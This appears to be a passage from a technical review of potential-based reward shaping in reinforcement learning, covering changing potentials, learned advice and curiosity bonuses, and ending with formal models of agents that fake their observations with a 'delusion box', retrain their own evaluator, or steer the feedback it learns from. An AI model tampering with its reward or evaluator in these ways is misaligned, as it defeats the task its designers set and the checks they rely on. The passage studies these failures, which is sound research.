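It is easy to write a program that breaks the pairing. After each step, the program scores the old and new states with the current evaluator, pays the agent the difference, and then updates the evaluator. With γ = 1, the reward is Φ_t(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t), which looks like an ordinary progress reward. But the next step starts from a score by the new version. A state that the agent passes through at step t contributes +Φ_{t−1}(s_t) on arrival and −Φ_t(s_t) on departure, and these no longer cancel. Over T steps, the total is

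Φ_{T−1}(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀) + Σ [Φ_{t−1}(s_t) − Φ_t(s_t)],

where the sum runs over the intermediate states, from t = 1 to T − 1.

For example, an agent might start in a state rated 0.5. The evaluator first rates each new state too high, at 0.9, and the update after each step lowers that rating to 0.5 before the agent leaves. Each move gives a reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so three moves give 1.2, although the updated rating of the agent's state is 0.5 throughout. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, the updated evaluator scores each state on arrival, and the same score is used on departure, so the three moves give a total reward of 0.

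The error rewards the agent for going where its evaluator is too optimistic, because the agent receives the inflated score and loses nothing when the rating is corrected. If updates raise the ratings instead, the agent is penalised for improvements it was never rewarded for. Each update may change a rating only slightly, but the extra terms accumulate. A drop of 0.01 at each state adds about 10 to the return over a thousand steps, which could easily exceed the task reward. The extra terms vanish once the evaluator stops changing, so the distortion is greatest while the agent is still learning. An agent that could deliberately influence its evaluator would have another reason to cause such drops.

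The remedy is to store the arrival score and reuse it at departure. Alternatively, the program can update the evaluator only between episodes, so that the theorem for fixed potentials covers each episode separately. Badnava and Mozayani (2017) do this in *A new Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Their potential is 0 except when the agent has just received a reward, when it depends on how the agent's running score compares with its best and worst episode scores so far. If those are 10 and 0, a running score of 4 gives a potential of 0.4. If the agent then sets a new best of 20, the same running score gives a potential of 0.2 in the next episode.

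### What a changing potential may depend on

Devlin and Kudenko write the potential as a function of state and time. The potential may change with time because of, for example, a timetable, a count of past visits or the agent's own learning. A proof of policy invariance has to describe a decision problem whose state includes whatever the potential depends on, so Bahrpeyma distinguishes five cases. He presents them as his own analysis of where Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 argument applies.

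| The potential depends on | Example in the corridor | What the invariance result covers |
|---|---|---|
| The step count alone | Brightness ratings that shrink by 1% per step | The task with a clock added to its state |
| A summary whose next value depends only on the present situation, such as a belief or visit counts | Ratings that fall with each visit to a square | The task with that summary added to its state |
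| The learner's internal quantities, such as its value estimates, stored experience or current policy | Ratings equal to the robot's current value estimates | A joint process of learner and environment |
| The full history, with no adequate summary | Ratings by a judge that reads the whole log | Complete histories rather than states |
| Information that arrives after the step | A recorded arrival score that a later version overwrites | Nothing, because the pairing fails |

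Typically, only the step count and, under an explicit assumption, the summary give a result that someone could check in the original task. Many self-assessed rewards instead depend on the learner's internal quantities, and Bahrpeyma warns against claiming invariance in the original task for these rewards.

This restriction is needed because the theorem compares two decision problems, each of which must have a definite reward for every step. If the robot's ratings come from its own parameters, a step from square 2 to square 3 might give a reward of 0.4 with one set of parameters and −0.1 with another. There is then no single shaped corridor to compare with the original, even though the telescoping works whatever the source of the ratings.

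Adding the parameters to the state gives a well-defined but different problem. Each action now moves the robot and changes what it has learned, and a policy can choose different actions on the same square depending on the parameters. Bahrpeyma describes this enlarged state space as enormous, evolving and specific to one learner. He adds that showing it to be a stationary process, as standard results require, would take further non-trivial work, which his review does not attempt. A proof about optimal behaviour in the enlarged problem would not imply that the robot behaves optimally in the corridor.

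The robot's table of estimates can rank actions wrongly when its ratings change. From square 2, stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left, then returning, is worth about 0.73. Suppose the robot rated square 2 at 0.5 when it last updated its estimate for "right", and at 0.2 when it last updated "left". If the estimates are otherwise accurate, subtracting these ratings leaves 0.4 for right and 0.53 for left, so the wrong action looks better. The theorem guarantees the right order at any one moment, but the table mixes estimates from different moments. With random ratings, further practice should even out these biases, because both actions are updated under the same mix of ratings. When the ratings depend on the robot's own behaviour, the mixes may differ.

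### Recomputing stored experience

Many agents keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they learn from repeatedly. The evaluator may have changed by the time an agent reuses a step, so the program must specify which version scores it. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of recomputing the reward. Mismatched recomputation keeps the old score for the state the agent left and updates only the score for the state it reached. Consistent recomputation rescores both states with the current version.

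Suppose the buffer holds steps from the corridor, recorded when squares 2 and 3 had ratings of 1 and 2, and the evaluator has since doubled both ratings. With γ = 0.9, mismatched recomputation gives a step from 2 to 3 a reward of 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, and a step back a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Shuttling between the squares forever then appears to be worth about 12.7, while walking to the door appears to be worth 1.7, including the task reward, so an agent trained on this data would learn to shuttle.

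With consistent recomputation, the step right earns 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 and the step back earns 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2. Shuttling forever is now worth −2 and walking to the door is worth −1.1. The difference is 0.9, the discounted value of the task reward, which is the same as without shaping.

Consistent recomputation also uses one version of the evaluator at both ends of a step. In the earlier example, this practice added 1.2 to the three moves because a new version took over between steps. It is safe here because the same version scores every step in the buffer, so the scores cancel between steps. An agent that stores the faulty rewards and never recomputes them keeps the error in its buffer.

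Each time the evaluator changes, however, consistent recomputation gives the agent a new problem. The best policy stays the same, but the correct value of every action shifts with the ratings. A neural network trained on this data has to keep learning new values, and neither theorem shows that it will succeed. Bahrpeyma treats whether it can as a separate question about optimisation.

### Using the agent's own value estimate

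The optimal value function, V*, is a perfect potential, but the agent doesn't know V* while it is still learning. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of V* instead. The potential is Φ(s) = ηV(s), where V(s) is the agent's highest current action-value estimate in state s and the constant η sets the strength of the shaping. The potential therefore changes as the agent updates its estimates.

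This potential depends on the learner's internal quantities, and it uses the same version at both ends of every update, so Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not settle whether the agent will learn the original task. Adamczyk and colleagues instead proved convergence directly for one learning procedure. The agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, stores its estimates in a table, and updates the whole table in repeated sweeps. Each sweep adds the shaping reward γηV(s′) − ηV(s) to the usual update, which gives

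new Q(s, a) = r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η) E[V(s′)].

The proof shows that this update is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Repeated sweeps then lead to the same final table from any starting point. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d. Their values of V also differ by at most d in every state. After one sweep, the term −ηV(s) can contribute a difference of at most |η|d, and the last term at most γ|1 + η|d. The new tables therefore differ by at most

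(|η| + γ|1 + η|) d.

The update is a contraction if the factor in brackets is below 1. For a positive η, this requires η + γ + γη < 1, or η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For an η between −1 and 0, the factor is −η + γ(1 + η), which is always below 1. The proof therefore covers −1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

The final table must stay the same after a further sweep. Writing V for its state values, moving ηV(s) to the left-hand side and taking the best action gives

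(1 + η)V(s) = max over a of { r + γE[(1 + η)V(s′)] }.

This is the Bellman equation of the original task, with (1 + η)V in the place of V₀, the original task's optimal value function. So V = V₀/(1 + η), and the potential, which is η times V, settles at

Φ = ηV₀/(1 + η).

The final action values are Q₀ − ηV₀/(1 + η), where Q₀ and V₀ are the optimal action values and state values of the original task. The subtracted term depends only on the state, so the best action is unchanged. The paper's theorem omits the η from the numerator of the potential, but its proof and its formula for the action values include it.

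In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the upper limit on η is about 0.053. With η = 0.05, the potentials settle at about 0.043 for square 2 and 0.048 for square 3, or roughly 5% of the true values. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the limit is about 0.005, so with η in the proven range, a positive potential never exceeds about 0.5% of the true value. Adamczyk and colleagues got their best overall results on Atari games with η near 2, which is far outside this range, and they used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

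The tabular tests also used values of η above the limit. In a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, where the limit is about 0.11, learning kept getting faster until η reached about three times that value. The fastest learning took roughly 20% fewer sweeps than learning without shaping. The limit is probably lower than these results partly because the proof has to allow for a worst case, in which the estimates for a state and its successor err in opposite directions. With η = 0.3, such errors could grow by a factor of 1.34 in one sweep. If all the estimates err by the same amount in the same direction, one sweep shrinks the error to 0.8 × 1.3 − 0.3 = 0.74 of its size, compared with 0.8 without shaping.

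At the other end of the range, η = −0.5 gives a final potential of −V₀, so the best states have the lowest potential. The sweeps still converge to the right policy, but in the experiments with neural networks, negative values of η performed worse than no shaping.

For an agent that only estimates state values, the shaping turns out to be a change of scale. The temporal-difference error becomes

r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

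The agent makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose learning rate is multiplied by 1 + η and whose reward is divided by the same factor. So in this simple case the self-assessment adds no information about the task, and any gain in speed comes from larger updates. For agents that learn action values, Adamczyk and colleagues derive the same rescaling plus an extra term that depends on how far each action's estimated value falls below the highest estimate. They also prove that no fixed potential would produce the same updates.

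Bahrpeyma places bootstrapped shaping in his strongest class of guarantees, but he explains that this classification applies only to the form of the reward. A particular update rule may still fail to converge, and an implementation with neural networks and a replay buffer may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Turning advice into a potential

Agents can also learn a potential from someone else's advice. Experts often find it easier to recommend actions than to rate states, but turning their recommendations directly into potentials can discourage the recommended actions. Suppose an expert gives the action she wants to encourage a potential of 1 and every other action, in every state, a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the agent receives a progress reward of 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the recommended action and then a different one.

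Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed that the agent work out a suitable potential for itself. The expert supplies any reward function A(s, a), for example 1 for each recommended action and 0 otherwise. Alongside its ordinary estimates, the agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a) as if its reward were −A. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies

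Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the progress reward equals the expert's advice on average. For a corridor robot that always steps right and receives advice of 1 for doing so, with γ = 0.9, Φ is −1 on square 3 and −1.9 on square 2. Stepping right from square 2 then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1.9 = 1, as the expert intended.

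The agent learns the potential Φ while learning the task, so Φ keeps changing. Harutyunyan and colleagues paired the versions of Φ correctly and concluded that shaping lowers the value of each action by its initial potential, Φ₀(s, a). This would mean that if Φ starts at zero everywhere, the agent can still find the optimal policy by choosing the action with the highest learned value.

Their experiments seemed to support the method. In a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the advice was to move right or down. An agent that received the advice as a plain bonus found a loop that kept earning it reward, and took longer to reach the goal as training continued. An agent with the learned potential learned faster than one without advice. In a second test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, and the advice was to push the cart the way the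 pole was leaning. At the end of training, agents with the learned potential balanced it for 9,982 steps on average, compared with 9,511 for the plain bonus and 5,115 without advice.

Behboudian and colleagues, who included Harutyunyan, later found an error in the proof. Φ₀ is the correct offset only for the first state and action the agent encounters. If the sum starts at step t instead, the remaining term is −Φ_t(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time. This offset differs between actions and is no longer zero once the agent has learned anything from the advice.

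The two claims in the 2015 paper also conflict with each other. If the progress reward equals the advice on average, an agent that learns from it and picks the action with the highest value is in effect trained on the task reward plus the advice. This is the same as adding the advice directly as a bonus, which can change the optimal policy. The original experiments didn't show this problem, and they used only advice that pointed towards success.

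Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a 2-by-2 grid. Reaching the goal earned 1, and the expert gave 1 for each move away from it. They set γ to 0.3, so reaching the goal after one other step was worth only 0.3, less than the immediate reward for following the advice. The agent using the 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even when they raised its initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5. Bahrpeyma therefore moves the method from his strongest class of guarantees to his weakest, which covers methods supported mainly by experiments. The error also undermines Badnava and Mozayani's guarantee, because their potential depends on the action through its immediate reward and their published algorithm does not correct for this.

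The fix is the same as for a fixed potential that rates actions, except that the agent adds back the current Φ_t(s, a). With this change, the agent found the optimal policy in the 2-by-2 grid despite the bad advice. But when the expert recommended moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent given no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues trace the slowdown to the difference between old and new potentials. With positive advice, Φ starts at zero and becomes more negative as the agent learns. Suppose a recommended action had a potential of −0.5 when the agent last updated its value, leaving the learned value 0.5 too high. If the potential has since fallen to −1.5, adding it back underestimates the action's value by 1. The expert's recommendation then counts against the action until the learned value adjusts to the new potential.

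They therefore proposed *policy invariant explicit shaping*, a method that does not change the reward. The agent learns its ordinary values from the task reward only, and learns Φ separately. When choosing an action, it maximises Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the advice has no influence, and the agent is an ordinary learner with the usual guarantee. In the small grid, the agent found the optimal policy even with bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent in the small grid, the 20-by-20 grid and the pole-balancing task. In the small grid, however, the researchers chose the number of episodes to suit the advice, using 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A user who doesn't know whether the advice is good could not do this, and a larger number prolongs the effect of bad advice.

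## Proofs for rewards that track what the agent knows

The theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover learning-progress rewards, because they depend on what the agent already knows as well as on where it is. The same is true of confidence scores and, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), of almost all curiosity rewards.

One such reward is a small bonus divided by the number of times the agent has visited its current square in the episode. Suppose the bonus is 0.02, γ is 0.995, and the agent is one step from a goal worth 1. Waiting one step reduces the discounted value of the goal by 0.005, but the second visit to the square gives a reward of 0.01 and the third about 0.007, so the agent does best to wait at least twice before finishing. These rewards depend on the visit count, so the square alone does not determine them.

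A potential can also depend on the past. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use a potential that grows with the number of subgoals the agent has reached, which cannot always be determined from its current position. For tasks that never end, they prove policy invariance for a potential Φ(h), where h is the history of visited states. In tasks that end, the final history must have a potential of zero, just as a final state must.

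The telescoping argument works for potentials defined on histories as well as on states. It is hard to apply to curiosity rewards because designers rarely write them as differences of a potential, and because an agent's knowledge usually outlasts the episode in which the agent gained it.

### What an honest estimate of success can earn

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success at the end and nothing before, and γ is 1. After history h, the agent estimates its probability of success, p(h), assuming that it keeps following its present policy. Call the estimate *calibrated* if it is the correct probability given everything in h. Averaging over the actions the policy might choose and the observations that might follow then gives

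p(h) = E[p(h′)],

where h′ is the history one step later. The expected change in the estimate is zero. If the agent could predict that its estimate would be higher after the next step, its present estimate would be too low.

The expected change from taking action a is Q(h, a) − p(h), where Q(h, a) is the probability of success if the agent takes a and then returns to its policy. This difference, called the action's *advantage*, is positive for actions better than the policy's average and negative for worse ones.

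Suppose an agent must say which of two equally likely boxes contains a prize, and can first consult a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If it uses the sensor half the time and guesses otherwise, its estimated chance of success is 0.65. Choosing the sensor raises that estimate to 0.8, a gain of 0.15, and choosing to guess lowers it to 0.5, a loss of 0.15. Once the agent learns to use the sensor every time, its estimate is 0.8 both before and after it consults the sensor. Using the sensor then earns no progress reward, although the sensor is as useful as before.

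An agent that always uses the sensor but starts with an estimate of 0.5 gains 0.3 on every attempt. The whole gain comes from its initial underconfidence, since it acts no better than usual. Overconfidence after the reading also produces a gain. Positive expected progress therefore means that either the action was better than usual or an estimate was miscalibrated, and we can't tell which from the reward alone. A single rise can also be luck, since a calibrated agent acting as usual makes zero progress only on average.

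When γ is below 1, γV(next) − V(now) averages zero until the task reward arrives, as it does with the perfect rating in the corridor.

If the estimate ends at the actual outcome, 1 or 0, the progress rewards add up to the outcome minus the first estimate. With a frozen evaluator, the first estimate is the same for every policy, so the total ranks policies exactly as the task reward does. But if the evaluator is recalibrated whenever the policy changes, every policy has an average total of zero. For an agent that always guesses, the estimate starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.5 on average. For one that always uses the sensor, it starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.8 on average. The progress rewards still show which actions do better than the policy's average, but comparing whole policies requires the task reward.

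### Confidence in the true answer

The zero-change property applies to the probability of a fixed event. For example, the agent's probability for "the prize is in box A" starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances. Its probability for whichever box holds the prize rises on average, because evidence tends to favour the truth.

Take the logarithm of that probability, in base 2. It is −1 before the reading. Afterwards it is −0.32 if the sensor was right and −2.32 if it was wrong, which averages −0.72. The expected rise is 0.28 bits. In general, if y is the true answer and o is the new observation,

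E[log p(y | h, o) − log p(y | h)] = H(y | h) − E[H(y | h, o)],

where H is the entropy, a measure of the agent's uncertainty. The right-hand side is the *information gain*. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the observation has no bearing on the answer. An agent with calibrated beliefs can therefore expect a positive reward every time it gathers relevant evidence, even if it always does so.

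If the agent treats the 80% sensor as 99% reliable, its log-probability for the true answer falls by 0.34 bits on average, because it gives that answer only a 1% chance whenever the sensor is wrong. Computing a reward from this change requires the true answer, which a trainer may have, as in some confidence rewards for language models. An agent without the answer can instead reward itself for the drop in its own entropy. The two rewards have the same average if the agent's beliefs are calibrated, but the overconfident agent would give itself a reward of 0.92 bits.

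Rewarding information can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose using the sensor reduces the reward by 0.35. Guessing is worth 0.5 and using the sensor is worth 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, but a bonus of 0.28 for the information raises the second figure to 0.73. Guessing ranks first again if the potential is minus the entropy and is set to zero at the end, as the theorem for fixed potentials requires. The total shaping reward is then 1 whether the agent guesses or uses the sensor, because setting the final potential to zero rewards an agent that guesses for all the uncertainty it never resolved.

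### Taking the bonus back

Any sequence of bonuses F₀, F₁, F₂, … is close to the potential-based form. Let U_t be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is a potential-based reward with Φ_t = −U_t. The program doesn't need to compute U_t, because it only adds the difference, F_t, to the reward. The bonus can still change the best policy because the agent's actions affect the total bonus, U₀.

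*Potential-based intrinsic motivation* removes that influence at the last step. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced the method. In an episode of N steps, the program pays every bonus as usual until the last step, when it pays

−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + ⋯ + F_{N−2}/γ).

Dividing by γ compensates for the delay, so the discounted total is zero. At any moment in the episode, the agent has an amount left to give back from earlier bonuses, and its present action can't change that amount. It will also give back any bonus it receives from now on, so those bonuses cancel. The best action is therefore the same as without the bonus.

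The proof requires that the episode ends and that the program recognises the last step. Each bonus must also be independent of the agent's later actions. If a bonus from step 2 depended on the action at step 5, that action could change the debt. Most curiosity rewards meet this condition, but *empowerment*, which measures how much influence an agent's actions have on future states, generally doesn't.

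Forbes and colleagues later generalised the method to *generalized reward matching*, which can take a bonus back earlier or in instalments. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the program takes back at step t:

F′_t = F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t, i) F_i, summed over i from 0 to t.

The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the program can't take a bonus back before paying it. The bonuses themselves must again be independent of later actions. With a constant bonus of 1, four steps and γ = 0.9, two of the possible schedules are:

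| Step | Original bonus | Taken back at the end | Taken back one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Last | 1 | −3.72 | −1.11 |
| Discounted total | 3.44 | 0 | 0 |

The one-step schedule is an ordinary progress reward whose potential is the latest bonus divided by γ. An agent gains reward when it enters a more interesting area and loses a little for each step it stays there.

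Forbes and colleagues also claim, slightly too strongly, that every potential-based reward that preserves optimal behaviour is an instance of reward matching. Matched bonuses always have a discounted total of zero, whereas the corridor robot's potential-based rewards add up to −1. The proof assumes that no bonus is fully cancelled on the step that gives it, but the matching conditions require the last bonus to be cancelled this way. For potentials that end at zero, the two totals differ only by the starting term, −Φ(s₀), so the difference does not change which policies are optimal.

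The final penalty that cancels earlier bonuses can be very large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 500-step episode requires a penalty of about 150 on the last. An inexperienced agent may therefore assign low values to the places it reaches late in an episode, which are often the ones it most needs to explore. To address this, Forbes and colleagues propose subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the expected result is zero on every step, including the last.

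A long delay also has an advantage. They argue that an agent takes longer to connect a distant penalty with the bonuses that caused it, so it keeps following the bonuses as hints in the meantime. An agent that predicted the penalty perfectly would have no reason to follow them. The bonuses therefore help exploration only until the agent learns to predict the penalty, and the guarantee describes its behaviour after that.

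### Correcting the bonus with value estimates

Policy invariance requires only that the best actions remain the best, so the agent doesn't have to give back all of its bonus reward. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust a bonus only when it would otherwise change which actions are best. They developed this method after finding that, in a hard exploration game, taking back the whole bonus worked less well than leaving a curiosity bonus unmodified.

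Let V be the value of the present state on the task alone, and Q the value of the action under consideration. Let V_I be the largest bonus total the agent can collect from this state while acting optimally on the task. For an action that is worse than the best, the ideal version of the method limits the bonus to

V − Q + V_I − γV_I(next) − ε,

where ε is a tiny positive number. For an optimal action, it raises the bonus to at least V_I − γV_I(next).

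Suppose an agent can finish with action A, worth 1 with no bonus, or action B, worth 0.8 before any bonus. The newer method leaves a bonus of 0.1 for B unchanged, because A is still worth more. A bonus of 0.5 would make B worth 1.3, so the method cuts it to just under 0.2. Potential-based intrinsic motivation would cancel both bonuses. The newer method also works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on later actions.

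The ideal formula uses the optimal values, but an agent that knew them would already know the best policy. A real agent has to substitute the estimates of its *critic*, the part that predicts future reward. If the critic wrongly values A at 0.7 and B at 0.8, the formula limits A's bonus to just under 0.1, so the bonus can't make A look better than B, even though trying A would expose the mistake.

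The formula also prevents the bonus from affecting the choice between equally good actions, because policy invariance requires all of them to remain optimal. Early in a task with rare rewards, a critic may value every action at zero. Applied literally, the formula would then raise the smaller bonuses until every action looked equally attractive, and the bonus would no longer direct exploration.

### Treating knowledge as part of the state

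The schemes that cancel out the agent's progress rewards do so at the end of every episode, as if its knowledge lost its value there. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that what an agent learns in one episode can still help it in the next, and they include the agent's knowledge in the state instead.

In a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, the agent doesn't know which task it faces. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible task, and updates them as it goes. The state consists of the physical state and the complete history of states, actions and rewards. A policy chooses an action for every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm, including how the agent explores and when it stops.

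Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. Moving to or from a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. The bush has food with probability 0.1, and if it does, each meal there gives 150. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, and moving to the bush for good is worth 280 on average. Trying one meal on the bush and returning if there is no food is worth about 600. A caterpillar that plans as if it will never learn anything compares only the first two options and stays on the weed.

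The example also shows that an honest estimate can fall while the agent is exploring well. Just before the first meal on the bush, the caterpillar's prospects are worth 637. Nine times out of ten it finds nothing, and their value drops to 394. Success is valuable enough to keep the average at 637, counting the meal and the discount. A reward for rising estimates would therefore usually penalise the caterpillar for the meal from which it learns where to eat.

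Lidayan and colleagues prove that, for this larger process, a shaping reward is guaranteed to preserve optimal learning algorithms if and only if it has the form γΦ(h′) − Φ(h). Their setting is *meta-learning*, where an outer training process improves a learning algorithm by running it on many tasks drawn from the prior. Only the outer process receives the shaping reward, so the reward isn't evidence about the task.

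The "if" half holds because the shaping rewards telescope, leaving only −Φ(h₀), where h₀ is the starting history. For the "only if" half, suppose a shaping reward differs from the potential-based form by Δ on some step. Lidayan and colleagues construct a task in which two actions differ in true value by Δ/2. The shaping reward shifts the comparison by Δ in the opposite direction, so the worse action appears better. As with the original theorem, this proves only that the shaping reward is harmful in some task.

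If the learner has a limited lifetime, the potential has to be zero at the end of it. This is reasonable when the potential measures knowledge, since the learner can no longer use it. An optimal learning algorithm need not find the best policy for the particular task it faces. With γ = 0.5, staying on the weed is worth 42 and trying the bush is worth about 14, so the optimal caterpillar stays on the weed and never finds out whether the bush is rich. By the theorem, shaping won't change this choice.

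### Potentials that never fall

Most reinforcement learning searches for a good policy in one task, not for a good learning algorithm. If the potential measures everything the agent has learned in training, its value carries over from one episode to the next. The shaping rewards in an episode of N steps add up to γ^N Φ(end) − Φ(start), and the agent can raise Φ(end) by learning something new.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that this influence eventually becomes negligible if the potential is bounded and never falls. If it lies between 0 and 1, for example, it can rise by 0.01 or more in at most 100 episodes. After the last of these, any artificial advantage one policy gains over another by learning something new is less than 0.01, so a policy that maximises the shaped return is within 0.01 of optimal on the task. The theorem doesn't establish when that last episode comes, and it could be very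 late in training.

The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. With γ = 0.9, once the potential has settled at 1, the agent receives −0.1 at every step, so it could avoid some of these penalties if it were able to end an episode early. Lidayan and colleagues therefore add the remaining penalties to the last step when an episode ends early.

Measures of accumulated experience meet the condition most easily. The number of different levers an agent has tried can't fall, and it can't exceed the number of levers. The farthest distance the agent has ever reached also qualifies if the environment is finite. The record has to last throughout training, because an agent that starts a new record in each episode can collect the same reward every time. This is why rewarding only a new best within the episode failed in the example with states A and B.

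Prediction error isn't a safe potential because it rises when the agent turns towards a television showing static and falls when it turns away. Lidayan and colleagues split curiosity into two safer parts. The first uses a frozen model to score how unfamiliar each state looks, which gives an ordinary fixed potential. The second is the best accuracy the agent's learned model has reached so far on a fixed set of test transitions, a form of learning progress that doesn't reward the agent for forgetting something and learning it again. Designers can occasionally update the frozen model and the test set between episodes, but each test set has to stay in use long enough for the potential to settle.

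Lidayan and colleagues also count information gain among the rewards that naturally satisfy the condition, with the agent's certainty as the potential. Certainty rises on average, but it can fall on a particular run. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the prize is in box A, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time points to box B. The agent is now 50% sure, and its entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1. The sensor points to box B on 18% of readings. The theorem requires a potential that never falls on any history, so it doesn't cover information gain. A version for potentials that rise on average may be provable, but it would need a different argument.

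A calibrated estimate of success changes by zero on average, so it can meet the condition of never falling only if it never changes. The highest estimate so far meets the condition, but once an agent has been certain of success, rightly or wrongly, it can gain nothing more from that potential.

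## Models of an agent that can influence its own evaluator

The proofs so far cover evaluators that are wrong, that change, or that depend on what the agent knows. An agent may also be able to raise its rating on purpose, for instance by covering a sensor or retraining the part of itself that rates it. Formal models of such agents differ mainly in whether the agent can influence its observations, the evaluator, or the feedback the evaluator learns from.

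### An agent that controls its observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an idealised agent with a *delusion box*, a program that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent writes this program as part of each action and can use it to replace any observation with any other. The agent is based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience.

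If the reward arrives as part of the observation, the agent can use the box to set it to the maximum, 1, on every step. Ring and Orseau work out when it will do so. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it could earn without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Ignoring it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), which assumes that every world without a box offers a reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at a lower p. This threshold is two-thirds for an agent that could earn 0.5 per step without the box, and about 91% for one that could earn 0.9.

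Giving an agent an aim other than reward does not stop it from misusing the box. An agent that recognises its goal from its observations can fabricate them when that is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent rewarded for correct predictions can make the box show a predictable sequence. Both agents lose their real observations, whereas the reward-seeking agent overwrites only its reward and still observes everything else.

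The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, meaning observations it could not have predicted. It learns little from a program it wrote itself, so it does better to observe the environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives two conditions for this result. The agent must be unable to predict the environment, and the box must be unable to produce all observations at random with equal probability. A box with a true random generator could attract this agent because its output is unpredictable, just as television static attracts a curious agent.

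In a second model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simple version of this model, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. With the box, it earns the maximum reward for as long as its original program keeps running, so it can lose reward only by losing that program.

Ring and Orseau call most of their results statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to be almost certain that the delusion box exists.

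### Tampering with the evaluator or with its input

A delusion box feeds false information to an intact evaluator. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this input tampering and distinguish it from reward function tampering, in which the agent changes the program that computes the reward. A self-rating robot would tamper with the input by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera, and with the reward function by retraining its own rating network. Everitt and colleagues do not count it as tampering when the agent merely finds situations that an intact evaluator overrates.

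They analyse both kinds with *causal influence diagrams*, whose arrows run from the agent's actions to what they affect, including later rewards. However capable an agent is, it can have an *instrumental goal* to change something, meaning a reason to change it as a means to reward, only if a chain of arrows leads from an action through that thing to a reward. If such a chain exists, the agent may have that goal, but the diagram alone can't establish that it does.

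The main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The grid also has two control tiles, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and stepping on a tile switches the reward for that object between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent that learns the best policy sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, arrows lead from the agent's first action to the next reward function, and from there to the next reward.

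Stepping on a control tile counts as tampering only because the designer has decided that the tiles belong to the reward function and that the agent should leave them alone. Tampering is harder to define for an agent that rates itself, because ordinary learning also changes the part that does the rating.

### Steering what the evaluator learns

Evaluators often learn what to reward from feedback, and an agent that acts during this learning may be able to choose the feedback the evaluator receives. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and then judges success by the answer. The child receives a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because succeeding as a banker is easier.

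Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process by the probability it gives to each reward function after each complete history. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point onward, the agent's actions can't change the expected reward function. It is *uninfluenceable* if the probabilities come entirely from facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't change.

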